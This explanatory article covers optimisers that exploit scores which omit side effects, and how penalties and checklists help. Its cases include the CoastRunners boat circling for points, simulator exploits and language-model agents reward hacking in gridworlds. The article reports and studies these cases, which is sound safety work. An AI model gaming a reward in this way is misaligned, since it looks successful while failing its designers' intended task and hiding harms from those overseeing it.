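# Controllers that exploit scores which leave out side effects, and how penalties change their behaviour

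## Controllers, scores and side effects

A controller is the program or neural network that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions. On a small wheeled robot, it might turn eight distance readings into two motor speeds; in a racing game, it turns the state of the race into steering and throttle. People can write controllers by hand, but this is slow and difficult, and since the early 1990s roboticists have often used an automatic search instead. The search procedure, or optimiser, runs a controller, gives its behaviour a number called the score, and looks for another controller with a higher score. The designer's intentions affect the search only through the score.

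Suppose a controller has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase does not change a score that counts only the box, so if the route through the vase is quicker, the best-scoring controller breaks it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used this example to introduce what it called negative side effects. A side effect is a change to the machine, its surroundings or other agents that the designer cares about but the task description does not mention.

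### How an optimiser raises the score

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of controllers. Each has a genome, a string of symbols that sets, for instance, the connection strengths of a small neural network. The first genomes are random, and so is the robots' behaviour. Each robot runs a trial, and a fitness function scores its performance. The algorithm keeps the genomes of the high scorers, swaps stretches between pairs of them (crossover) and changes a few symbols at random (mutation). The offspring run the next trial, and the cycle repeats for many generations. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe a simple case in which populations of 80 controllers evolved to drive a two-wheeled robot through a looping maze. Eight distance sensors fed eight input neurons, and two output neurons controlled the wheels.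 The fitness function rewarded moving through the maze efficiently. Nobody had programmed the robots to steer, but in under 100 generations most of them drove round without hitting the walls.

Reinforcement learning more often works on one controller, which the field calls a policy, and adjusts it little by little. At each time step the controller receives a description of the situation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. The score for an episode (one trial run, from the start to a time limit or a terminating event such as a fall) is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

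G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ at 0.9, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Discounting also shrinks penalties. If the tenth reward is −20, it adds only −20 × 0.9⁹, or about −7.7, to the sum. Even when the designer penalises damage, late damage therefore lowers the sum less than the same damage would if it happened immediately.

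To raise G, the policy-gradient methods that Santana teaches run the controller with partly random actions and use the resulting rewards to estimate which small change to the network's parameters would increase the expected score fastest. They make that change and repeat the process. The update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected score, ∇J for its direction of steepest increase and α for the step size.

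Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that in evolution the score covers a robot's entire evaluation, while traditional reinforcement learning gives a reward at every step. A reinforcement learning designer can therefore penalise a collision when it happens, whereas an evolutionary designer has to include the penalty in the total score for the trial.

### Side effects and specification gaming

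Scores can also go wrong in ways unrelated to side effects. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title to mean behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The researchers had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm flipped it over so that the bottom face was on top.

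Amodei and colleagues had drawn the line between the two failures four years earlier, using "reward hacking" for the second, and Lehman carried the distinction over to evolution. A side effect, in Lehman's account, is collateral damage on the way to a goal that the machine does reach. Reward hacking raises the score without reaching the goal. Take an office-cleaning robot. If it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, the office still ends up clean. If its score depends on how few messes it sees and it shuts its eyes, the office stays dirty. (Or it may earn points for each mess it cleans up, and make new messes to clean.)

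Usage has since become a little looser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as one thing, and separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but a glitch or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. These categories overlap, since rewards and environments together define a task. For someone repairing a score, it is still more useful to ask the older question first, which is whether the job got done. If it did, the part of the score that measures the task may be fine, and something needs adding to it. If it didn't, the measure of the task is suspect, and a penalty for side effects won't fix it.

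Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects should be common because a score covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value. An optimiser may therefore cause a major disruption in return for "even a tiny advantage" on the task. They add that such disruptions will tend to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

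*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells with two scores. The agent receives the first, a reward function. The second, a performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way, and on the shorter route the agent pushes it into a position from which it cannot push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points if the box is left in a corner and 5 if it is left against a wall, but the reward function includes no such penalty.

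If the short route takes five steps and leaves the box in a corner, while a careful detour takes seven, the reward is 45 for the short route and 43 for the detour. Any competent optimiser will therefore make the irreversible change to save two steps. The performance function gives the routes 35 and 43 respectively. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on their worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden measure wherever the two measures differed. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for supplying a term that the designer left out.

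### The boat-racing agent

The best-known case of a faulty score involves both failures. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained by reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

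The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which controller is best unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, each reward equals the rise in a fixed measure of progress, so going round a loop earns nothing overall. The targets did not have this property, and CoastRunners gave no points directly for getting nearer to the finish. If circling earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ is 0.9, the discounted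 sum is 10. Finishing the race ends that stream of points, so it would have to earn more than 10 to be the better choice.

The score covered only targets and left out the race, the fires and the collisions, so the agent did not race, and it caught fire and crashed. Strictly, the fires and collisions fall outside Lehman's definition, which covers collateral damage done on the way to the goal, because the boat never reached the goal. The designer would still object to the crashes, and they need a separate fix from the failure to race. A penalty for collisions might have produced a boat that circled the lagoon more carefully, while a large reward for finishing might have produced one that rammed its way around the course.

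The story is weaker evidence about the crashes than about the circling. OpenAI reports a score for the whole strategy but not for the same circling without collisions, so readers cannot tell whether hitting other boats raised the score or just didn't lower it enough to matter.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran a gridworld version of the boat race with language models choosing the moves. The models saw the grid and the available actions, but no statement of the task. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one reward-paying arrow tile and back off it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Unlike the loop in CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even by the flawed score, earning an average visible reward of 9.43 against 24.07 for laps, and no optimiser had selected it in that world. Çağatan and Zhao also ran a more relevant test, training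 smaller open models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on several of these gridworlds. The visible reward went up, while the hidden measure failed to improve and in some cases got worse.

### Who bears the damage

The burning boat and the boats it hit suggest sorting side effects by who or what they harm. Some harm the machine itself, as when a walking robot damages itself in a fall. Some harm its surroundings, such as the vase, scratched furniture or a shorted electrical socket. Others harm other agents, such as people in the same room or rival drivers on a track. Lehman uses much the same division when he lists the catastrophic actions a mobile robot must avoid while it learns.

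The sorting is useful because the three kinds of damage differ in how likely they are to lower a score that doesn't measure them directly. A machine that wrecks itself often stops scoring. Floreano and Keller's maze robots had a circular body with six sensors on one side and two on the other, and the score did not specify a direction of travel. The best robots all drove with the six-sensor side in front, since those going the other way were likelier to run into corners and less likely to reproduce. They also settled at about half their top speed and kept to it for another 100 generations. When the experimenters forced the speed up, collisions rose because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late. Crashes lowered these robots' scores by interfering with the task. Breaking a vase doesn't slow the robot that broke it, so it doesn't lower the score in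 this way. A designer can't count on damage to the machine lowering the score either, since the CoastRunners boat kept catching fire and still outscored human players.

Other agents add a further difficulty, because the harm depends on what they want. Amodei and colleagues describe side effects as a stand-in for what economists call negative externalities, which are costs that fall on someone with no say in the decision, and they note that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. It is harder to quantify whether one car wronged another than to detect with a sensor that they touched.

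### Worlds with nothing to break

Although scores omit so much, the research literature seldom reports controllers causing damage. Lehman attributes this to the simulated worlds used in evolutionary robotics, which are nearly always closed and "spartan". They consist of an enclosure, some walls and a few objects that the task requires, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. Richer worlds are harder to model, take more computation to simulate and often have no bearing on the research question. In a spartan world the robot cannot damage itself or anything important, so a score that omits damage would rank controllers the same way as a score that counts it.

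Moving a controller to a physical robot may not expose the gap either. Lehman reports that experimenters often build the real arena to resemble the simulated one, run the robot once, and watch it closely. When a robot does break, he says, the failure seldom seems important enough to publish. Lehman is an experienced practitioner, but he gives no count of experiments to support these observations. They do fit the way people build test worlds, and they mean that a controller may have a clean record in simulation only because there was nothing to hit. The omission then comes to light once the robot works among fragile objects and people. Lehman suggests adding hazards earlier, such as deep holes or fragile valuables in the standard maze task.

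A score that omits a harm may select for that harm or merely fail to select against it. In another of the experiments that Floreano and Keller review, robot predators evolved to catch robot prey, and their score depended only on how quickly they made the catch. After some generations they were so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. Hitting a wall did not raise their score, but they almost always caught the prey before they would have reached one, so avoiding walls no longer affected the score and mutations eroded the ability. The vase is a worse case because the damage saves time, so selection favours it. Anyone who writes or judges a score therefore needs to know when omitting a harm selects for it, and how adding a term for the harm changes the controller.

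The obvious term to add is a penalty, which subtracts an amount from the score for each unit of harm. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes early tests of its Gran Turismo racing agent against strong human drivers. The agent had trained with a negative reward for any collision it was involved in. Fewer collisions alone would not show that such a penalty works, because a parked car doesn't hit anyone either. Leike and colleagues accounted for this in their hidden performance functions, under which an agent that does nothing, and harms nothing, can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

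## Listing what a score leaves out

A designer can penalise only the harms that somebody has thought of, so the first step is to list possible harms. The best time to do this is before the optimiser runs, while the score is still easy to change. Designers can find items for the list by asking what the score does not measure, what the simulator does not model, and what an expert would take for granted.

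Each question is based on recorded failures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many of them from the researchers who ran the experiments. In most, the machine didn't do its job at all, so they are examples of specification gaming rather than side effects. They are still useful here because a designer looks for the quantity missing from the score in the same way in both cases.

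### What does the score not measure?

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, evolving their bodies and controllers together. To get creatures that walked, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep up their speed.

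A simulated creature can score well on average speed by falling over. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples about its base, its centre of mass travels 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A walking creature has to coordinate several joints to match that. The score measures speed but does not account for where the energy comes from, and a tall creature starts with plenty of energy because of its height.

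Anyone who watched Sims's creatures move could see that some tall ones gained speed by falling over. Sims kept the speed measure but first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, so tall creatures had already fallen before scoring began. Peter Krcah later scored creatures for jumping and also got some that were merely tall. For each term of a score, a designer can list every way to raise it without doing the job. For average speed, the list would include falling, sliding and being thrown.

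The list should also include the machine's own joints. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes training a simulated humanoid robot to walk on rough terrain. The score had included a penalty on twisting the waist, which Bora removed because it came from settings for a different robot, one that turns with its hips. The new controller then held the waist at its 45-degree limit on every step. Nothing in the logs showed the problem. The average reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected controller, and the robot fell in 2.8 percent of cases, against 5.3 percent. Some of the difference in reward may arise because the score had one penalty fewer to subtract, but that can't explain the difference in falls. This is a side effect in the strict sense, because the robot did walk, but a physical robot would have had its waist jammed against the stop the whole time.

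Bora gives a short derivation of why this happens. Suppose the score has no term for a joint angle q. Moving the joint still changes the score a little through its effect on other things, such as balance. Call that incidental effect g(q). If g rises steadily in one direction, however gently, the best value of q is the end of the joint's range. Now subtract a penalty μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the neutral angle and μ sets the penalty's strength. If g has a constant slope s, the best angle becomes

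q = q₀ + s/(2μ)

as long as that lies within the range. With a slope of 0.1 per radian and μ at 0.5, the joint settles 0.1 radians from neutral, or about 6 degrees. Without the penalty it goes all the way to 45. It is tempting to assume that a quantity will stay near its normal value if the score hardly depends on it, and the algebra shows that this is wrong. Bora concludes that every joint the controller can move needs a term in the score. In the final version the waist had a commanded angle to follow, and the score rewarded following it.

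A score can also include a term for a quantity and still barely measure it. Bora's robot had to stand still when the commanded speed was zero, and the score rewarded it by exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the speed of drift and σ was 0.5 metres per second. This curve is flat near its top, so a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still receives 0.85 of a maximum reward of 1. Even a slight advantage from stepping forward, such as easier balance, outweighs the loss. The robot crept forward on every command to stand. Adding a penalty proportional to the speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

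An average can also obscure a large error that is brief or confined to one joint. In a later stage, Bora used the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, to decide when to make a leg-lifting exercise harder. The lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians, yet the logged average was under 0.07 radians and met the threshold of 0.25 every time. With ten joints and a miss that lasts for 30 percent of the motion, an error of 1.03 radians adds only 1.03 × 0.3/10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. A designer who worries about a brief knock or one overloaded joint should therefore list the peak value rather than the mean. Bora's measurements come from one line of training runs on one simulated robot, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other machines, although the algebra does.

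### What does the simulator not model?

A score can penalise every obvious harm and still fail if the simulator calculates those harms wrongly. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs that brake a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and for every 10 metres of cable the program chooses how hard to brake the drums. A perfect program scored zero, and a program was penalised if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the load on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot slowed at more than 2.8 g, or if the force on the hook exceeded what the aircraft's structure could bear.

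Lehman and colleagues describe Feldt's attempt at this in 1997. (They put the aircraft on a carrier, whereas Feldt's paper has a runway.) He expected the problem to take many generations, but almost at once he had programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious, found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, and turned to the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, although the same programs would have wrecked the aircraft on a real runway.

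Some arithmetic would have exposed the error without a search for bugs. The system had to handle aircraft with up to 8.81 × 10⁷ joules of energy. Stopping an aircraft with that much energy within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 8.81 × 10⁷/335 newtons, or about 263 kilonewtons, so a reported force near zero is impossible. A designer can often calculate in advance the minimum force a task requires, and treat any result below it as a fault in the simulator.

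Lehman and colleagues don't record the repair. In the experiment that Feldt published the following year, the best of 80 programs still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed on about 1,299. These results suggest a hard problem rather than a loophole. Feldt warns that the evaluation environment is a single point of failure, because every program depends on it. Every simulator should come with a list of what it leaves out, and Feldt names two omissions, the inertia of the hydraulic system and the oscillation of the aircraft on the elastic tape.

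Other simulators give energy away. Sims's first simulator for swimming used Euler's method, which advances the motion in small time steps and treats velocities and forces as constant within each step. This works for ordinary motion, but with fast motion the errors add up. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly, and shot through the water at impossible speeds. A weight on a frictionless spring shows why twitching pays. Its energy ought to stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at each step by

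1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, a hundred steps add 1 percent to the energy. If the weight oscillates ten times faster, a hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different error, in the collision code. They threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed both errors, and the creatures that evolved afterwards moved according to the laws of physics.

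Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a similar problem with soft robots, whose bodies consist of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Lehman and colleagues report that the repair combined more damping at contact with the ground, a larger minimum body size and a new rule for the time step.

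Reinforcement learning on current simulators can produce much the same behaviour. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot and a simulation of it, with a reward only for progress in the desired direction. Some of their early controllers earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet rapidly, which slid the simulated robot forward but not the physical one. The researchers changed the settings for the softness and damping of contacts, then checked the fix by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid. Since this test needs no trained controller, a designer can run it before any optimisation, along with other extreme inputs that ought to produce no useful motion.

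Smaller inaccuracies also matter. Lupu and colleagues took ten controllers trained only in simulation and ran them on the physical robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest on the robot.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings how a robot moves, so they have no chance to learn what a harm looks like if the recordings never show it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines several that learned from 10,000 recorded rows of data from a walking robot, none of which showed a fall. When controllers trained inside the models that consisted of a single network, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 test episodes outside the models. Their imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those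 of a controller that the model's original developers had trained. An ordinary accuracy check would have passed the models, because they were accurate on recordings held back for testing. It would have been more informative to count how often each harm on the list occurs in the training data.

Lupu and colleagues point out that training on the physical machine avoids simulator errors, but the trial can still leave things out. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. According to Lehman and colleagues, the winning circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The list should therefore also include whatever the trial holds constant, such as the temperature, the floor or the individual machine.

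### What does an expert take for granted?

Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. An earlier, non-evolutionary optimiser had produced two families of designs that looked likely to be the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Optical engineers would not have thought to forbid this design, because none of them would have drawn it. Lehman and colleagues do not report how the team noticed the problem or what it did about it, though the obvious remedy is to limit thickness or penalize the use of glass. They conclude more generally that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts have but do not state. The same problem occurs in software, where GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, found loopholes in tests written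 with human programmers in mind.

Two neighbouring cases in the collection illustrate detection and repair. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the score. The proposed layouts scored very high, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks and dismissed them. Repairing a score by adding one exclusion for each absurd answer can take longer than people are willing to spend. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists amended their energy model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

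It is better to ask the expert for the lowest and highest acceptable values of every quantity the optimiser can vary, such as size, mass, speed or temperature, even where the limits seem too obvious to write down. For the lens, a column headed "thickness" would have been enough. This won't catch everything, because the assumptions behind such failures are, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, mostly details that never occurred to the designer. They expect the problem to continue outside simulators, and give the example of a system for directing traffic, whose designers might assume without noticing that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs.

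People recognise an absurd answer more easily than they foresee one, so it is sensible to add a short trial optimisation to the interview. Feldt (1999) proposed this for software requirements in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*. He evolved 400 versions of the aircraft-braking program and studied where they failed. Many failures on the hook-force limit formed clusters, and he traced these to the requirements, which gave the limit only for certain combinations of mass and speed. He suggested asking the client whether they wanted this or a limit that varied smoothly with both. None of the programs overloaded the cable, so it might have been stronger than necessary. Some programs were gentler on the pilot but worse at stopping before the end of the runway, and others were the reverse, so somebody had to decide which mattered more.

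Feldt noted that a project seldom has a simulator at such an early stage, and that the failures may reflect the weaknesses of evolved programs more than the difficulty of the task. These are serious objections to using the method for planning costs, but they matter less for finding omissions, because a single absurd winner is enough to show that something is missing. Somebody still has to look at the winner. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to watch their simulated solutions regularly, and to examine even harmless-looking design decisions as an adversary would.

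### How common are these failures?

Nobody knows how often optimisers do something other than what their designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose from them a "greatest hits" collection of 32. *AI Finds A Way* similarly collects 16 new first-hand accounts and 10 that were already public. People sent in these stories because the results had surprised them, and the editors kept the best. Neither collection counts the experiments in which the optimiser did what the designer wanted, so a rate can't be calculated from either.

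There is also a bias towards undercounting. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on. They say the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. That ranking doesn't show how many projects run into such a surprise. They suggest surveying practitioners, which would be a first step towards estimating that number.

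The newer robot studies report numbers, such as the 80 falls in 80 episodes, but each describes a single system. A designer can learn from the Sims story that a score for speed can select for falling over, but not whether this would happen in one project out of three or one out of three hundred. The failures are real and a list takes only an afternoon, so these cases are reason enough to write one, but they are a poor basis for deciding which entries deserve the most work.

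### A checklist of omitted quantities

Lupu and colleagues rewarded their robot only for progress and kept a record of what went wrong with their hardware. Walking wore holes in the robot's feet. It also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction. Impacts with the ground and accumulated stress cracked the printed parts, and one leg broke off during an experiment. The robot also got tangled in its own cables.

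A cheaper version of the robot had trouble with heat, and a torque calculation shows why. When a robot of mass m stands on n legs, each knee must supply a torque of

τ = (mg/n) L sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the distance from knee to foot and θ is the angle of the leg from the vertical. For the cheaper robot, with a mass of 0.98 kilograms on two legs at 45 degrees, this comes to about 0.54 newton-metres. Its knee motors had a nominal rating of 0.28. In a stress test with a heavy load on the robot, one of them reached 72 °C and shut down after about half an hour. A trial of a few seconds would have shown nothing wrong.

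The table extends the list to harms outside the machine.

| Quantity | What to ask before optimising |
|---|---|
| Wear | Which parts rub, bend or grind, and how will they look after a month of this motion? |
| Heat | How hot does each motor get over a full working session? |
| Torque | Does any joint exceed its continuous rating, or rest against its stop? |
| Impacts | What is the largest single force, as opposed to the average? |
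| Energy | How much does the motion use, and does any of it come from the starting pose or a simulator error? |
| Noise | How loud is the machine, and who has to listen to it? |
| Objects moved or broken | What is different about the room afterwards, apart from the task? |
| People | Who could be in reach, and what would they object to besides being hit? |
| Other machines | Can the controller gain by blocking, pushing or delaying them? |

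The designer should note next to each row whether the score includes the quantity and whether the simulator computes it. If the simulator computes it, adding a term to the score may be enough. If it doesn't, the term will have no effect, however large its weight. For example, a penalty on motor temperature changes nothing in a simulator whose motors never warm up. The designer then has to model the quantity, penalize a related one that the simulator does compute, such as torque instead of heat, or measure the quantity on the physical machine.

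## Judging which omissions an optimiser will exploit

A finished checklist may contain twenty omitted quantities, but the designer may only have time to deal with five. Some of the rest will stay harmless however long training runs, while the optimiser will push others to the worst value the machine can reach. The difference depends mostly on whether making the quantity worse frees something the optimiser can use to raise the score.

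### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general argument for expecting an optimiser to exploit any omission. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as speed, tidiness and quiet, and their utility rises with each one. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The score rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

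The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an ignored attribute were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the score and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute. This would increase the score, so the state would not be final.

A hypothetical delivery robot has 10 minutes per round, which it divides between x minutes moving boxes and y minutes steering carefully round the furniture. Its owner's utility is √x + √y, but its score counts only x. At the start, x is 2 and y is 8, so utility is 4.24. As the optimiser shifts minutes from care to boxes, utility rises to 4.47 at five minutes each, falls back to 4.24 when x reaches 8, and ends at 3.16 with no care at all. The score rises throughout, so anyone who checked at the halfway point would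 have concluded that the score worked.

The loss in this example is limited, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which losses have no limit. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unwanted. Second, at least one ignored attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete score pushes utility below any chosen level. For instance, if careful steering were worth ln y instead of √y, utility would fall without limit as y approached zero.

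Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is utility, C is the constraint and sᵢ is the attribute. This is the utility gained per unit of the shared resource. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and shrinks towards zero, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

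Sensitivity also helps in choosing what to score. If the score contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the optimiser does not waste resources, then small gains in score also raise utility. The delivery robot starts with a sensitivity of 0.35 for boxes and 0.18 for care, so counting boxes is the right choice at first. The two sensitivities become equal at five minutes each. Counting boxes is then no longer the right choice, and the owner should change the score.

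The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource, and that the optimiser runs to the end. Many real quantities don't compete. For example, a robot's colour has no effect on how many boxes it moves, so maximising the number of boxes moved doesn't favour any colour. The theorems describe what happens to the quantities that do compete, but the designer still has to work out which ones do.

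### Workers paid for one task out of several

Economists had studied much the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test results argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill what the tests covered. In factories, workers on piece rates may abuse shared equipment, much as a robot controller may wear out its own joints.

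Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best commission for a measured task when a second task can't be measured:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. If there is no noise and B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the best commission is 1 − C₁₂. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. When C₁₂ is 0.5, the best commission is half what it would be if the tasks were independent. When C₁₂ is −0.5, the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, and the best commission rises to 1.5.

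In one of their cases, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no commission, because the contractor takes some pleasure in working and will do a reasonable amount unprompted. This remedy doesn't work for controllers, since a constant score gives an optimiser no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. The distinction between substitutes and complements still applies, however. Careful steering and fast delivery are substitutes, while staying upright and walking fast are complements.

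*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to AI systems. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with a fixed total effort puts no more than the ideal amount into any quality its evaluation doesn't cover, and usually less. They accept that effort on a scored quality can also improve a related, unscored one, but argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it, as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with all the scored ones.

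### Robots that collected poison

These arguments depend on the assumption that the harm and the task compete. Haasdijk (2015) built this competition into a simulation in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*. A hundred e-pucks (small two-wheeled robots) drove among obstacles and pucks in a square arena about 330 robot lengths wide. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a new puck immediately appeared elsewhere.

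Each robot was active for about 2,000 time steps and then sat still for 200 as an "egg", receiving genomes from robots that passed close by, each with a count of the pucks its sender had collected. At the end of the egg phase, the robot compared two of these genomes, kept the one with more pucks, mutated it and used the result as its controller for its next life. A robot could therefore leave more descendants by living long and travelling far, which spread its genome to more eggs, or by collecting more pucks, which made its genome more likely to be kept.

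Haasdijk made these two routes conflict by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck cut the robot's remaining lifetime by 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, depending on the experiment. At 10 percent, a robot with 1,000 steps left would drop to 900 after one puck and 810 after a second. Haasdijk ran each experiment 32 times and added control runs in which the eggs chose parents at random.

The total number of pucks collected fell as the poison got stronger, partly because robots with shorter lives spent more of their time as eggs, which collect nothing. Per step of active life, the robots ended up collecting at almost the same rate at every poison level up to 20 percent. The rate fell appreciably only at 50 percent, and even then not dramatically. These penalties are heavy, since five pucks in quick succession leave a robot with 33 percent of the life it had left at the 20 percent level, and 3 percent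 at the 50 percent level.

To find out why the robots kept collecting, Haasdijk measured selection pressure with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings. Here, τ is the share of robot pairs in which the robot that collected more pucks also had more offspring, minus the share in which it had fewer. In the control runs, where pucks didn't count, Haasdijk used distance travelled instead, and τ stayed around 0.1. Ignoring ties, this means that the robot that travelled further had more offspring in about 55 percent of pairs. When pucks counted, τ for pucks was clearly higher than the control value at poison levels up to 20 percent and slightly higher at 50 percent. The comparison is rough because it uses different behaviours from different experiments, but it fits the collection rates.

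The control runs are the best evidence for the opposing view, that optimisers often avoid harm unaided. Those robots had the same bodies and met the same poison, and no penalty covered it. They learned to avoid the pucks, more so as the poison got stronger, because a shorter life meant fewer chances to spread a genome. The maze robots that slowed down unprompted are a similar case. But once the eggs began to select on pucks, the robots evolved to take the same damage, so a harm can lower a controller's chances and still persist if whatever comes with it raises them more.

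The robots had no harmless way to collect a puck. The experiment therefore measures how much damage robots evolve to accept for a task, not whether they would have evolved a gentler method if one had existed. The robots also could not sense their own age, so they could not save the pucks for late in life, when 20 percent of their remaining time would be very little.

### More capable controllers, worse results

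While Haasdijk varied the size of the harm, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the strength of the optimiser in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: the Atari game Riverraid, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, and a pandemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. For each environment, they defined a "true reward" to represent what the designer wants, then trained controllers on faulty versions of it. Across the four environments, they used nine faulty versions of three types.

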